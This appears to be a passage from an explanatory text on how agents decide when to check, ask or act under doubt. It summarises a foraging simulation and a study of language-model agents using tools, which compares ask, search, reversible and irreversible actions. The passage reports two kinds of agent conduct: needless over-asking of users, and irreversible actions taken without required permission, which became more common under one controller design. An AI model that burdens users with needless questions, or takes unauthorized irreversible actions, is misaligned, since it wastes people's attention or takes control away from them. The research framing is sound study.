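The rules above give a model only two choices, but an agent can often look for more evidence first. Researchers rarely measure how well it does this. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 64 benchmarks for agents that use computers or robots and found only three that explicitly assess whether the agent verifies the outcome of its actions. In the others, the quality of its checking affects the score mostly through whether it completes the task, so an agent that checks five times too often may get full marks.

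Szczecina (2026), in *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception*, compared all three choices in a simulation of animals looking for food. Each run started with 50 agents, 150 pieces of food and 20 predators that stayed in one place. The agents couldn't be sure which was which. Touching a predator killed them at once, and they starved if they ran out of energy. Szczecina wrote three policies by hand:

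- A *blind* agent approached anything that seemed more likely to be food than a predator.
- A *skeptical* agent approached or fled only if it was at least 65% sure. Otherwise, it usually took a random step.
- A *verifying* agent that was less than 65% sure stood still and used energy to take a better look, then followed the skeptical agent's rule.

Szczecina varied how often the agents saw the wrong label and ran each condition 20 times. When at most 10% of labels were wrong, all three kinds of agent survived for about 700 of the 750 steps, so caution made little difference. When half were wrong, the blind agents survived for about 200 steps. The verifying agents survived longest at every error rate.

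In a harder version, predators were more likely to look like food than food was to look like a predator. At the highest noise level, where a predator looked like food three times out of four, the skeptical agents did about as badly as the blind ones. Their default action, a random step, gave them little protection because it wasn't safe among hidden predators, and they still had to eat.

Starvation caused a larger share of the verifying agents' deaths as the noise increased. Szczecina attributes this to the time and energy they spent on checking. Part of the increase may have occurred because agents that avoided predators lived long enough to die of other causes. Verifying agents also ate more food on average at high noise levels because they lived longer, so checking was worthwhile overall, even if some of them starved because of it.

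Only the policy differed, so the simulation shows that the rules for handling doubt caused these changes. But it favors checking, because another look always gave better evidence and the mistake it helped avoid was fatal. The 65% threshold was fixed, so the results don't show how much checking would have been best.

### Language-model agents that ask too often

In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that use software tools on a person's behalf. At each decision, the agent can ask the user a question, search for information, take a reversible action, or take an irreversible one. It might ask for a phone number that is already in the user's contacts, or send a message to the wrong person because it didn't ask.

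Ordinary records of agents at work show only what happened after the choice the agent made. Liu and colleagues therefore saved the simulated environment at 1,036 decision points, made the agent try each available kind of action for one turn, and then let it finish the task in its usual way. They scored the result as

success − λ × interaction cost − η × critical error

where a critical error is an irreversible action without the required permission. They set both weights to 1. The table compares simple rules with the best single kind of action for each set of tasks:

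| Rule | Difference in score |
| --- | --- |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Always take a reversible action | −0.039 |
| Choose at random | −0.063 |
| Always ask the user | −0.165 |
| Always take an irreversible action | −0.210 |

Asking the user every time was worse than choosing at random and nearly as bad as always taking an irreversible action. Searching every time was close to the best fixed rule. Unlike searching, asking takes the user's attention, so the result depends partly on how many points Liu and colleagues deducted for each question.

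Critical errors were also no less common when the agent asked first, following in 4.3% of those cases compared with 3.7% of cases where it took an irreversible action immediately. The comparison isn't exact, because irreversible actions were available at only about a fifth of the decision points. But it suggests that asking once offers little protection if the agent can make the same mistake a few turns later.

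Liu and colleagues then trained a small language model, the controller, to predict these scores and choose what kind of action a larger agent would take. The agents were versions of Qwen3, an open-weight model. When the controller could step in throughout a task, it overrode the agent at 93% of decision points and lowered the agent's overall score by 0.071.

The solution was a stopping criterion. If the controller chose the same kind of action three times in a row, it handed control back to the agent for the rest of the task. It then overrode only 23% of decisions, and the overall score rose by 0.034 compared with the agent working alone. On 89 types of task that the controller had never seen, Liu and colleagues varied the number of repeats:

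| Repeats before handing back | Decisions overridden | Change in overall score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10% | +0.036 |
| 3 | 20% | +0.023 |
| 4 | 32% | +0.004 |
| 5 | 42% | −0.007 |

The agents did better when the controller interfered less. The criterion treats repetition as a sign that the controller has nothing new to contribute, rather than testing whether more information would change the decision, as the worked model does. Liu and colleagues couldn't establish that the trained controller did better than a fixed schedule of actions that intervened about as often, so the schedule may account for much of the gain.

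Two other rules, adapted from published methods for deciding when an agent should seek information, overrode every decision. They lengthened tasks by about half a turn and raised the interaction cost, while the controller with the stopping criterion lowered it. Agents also scored 0.15 and 0.14 points higher with the criterion than with those two rules.

These results show that needless intervention can hurt an agent, but they don't show that a penalty on doubt caused the intervention. The score penalized critical errors and interaction, and the controller was trained on cases where it intervened only once. Using it on nearly every turn put the agent in situations the training scores didn't cover. The best action was also hard to identify, since it changed at 345 of 725 decision points when Liu and colleagues repeated the scoring three times.

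Critical errors became more common in every test of the stopping criterion for which Liu and colleagues reported them, even though the overall score improved. A developer who considered an unauthorized, irreversible action a hundred times as bad as a failed task might therefore prefer the agent without the controller.
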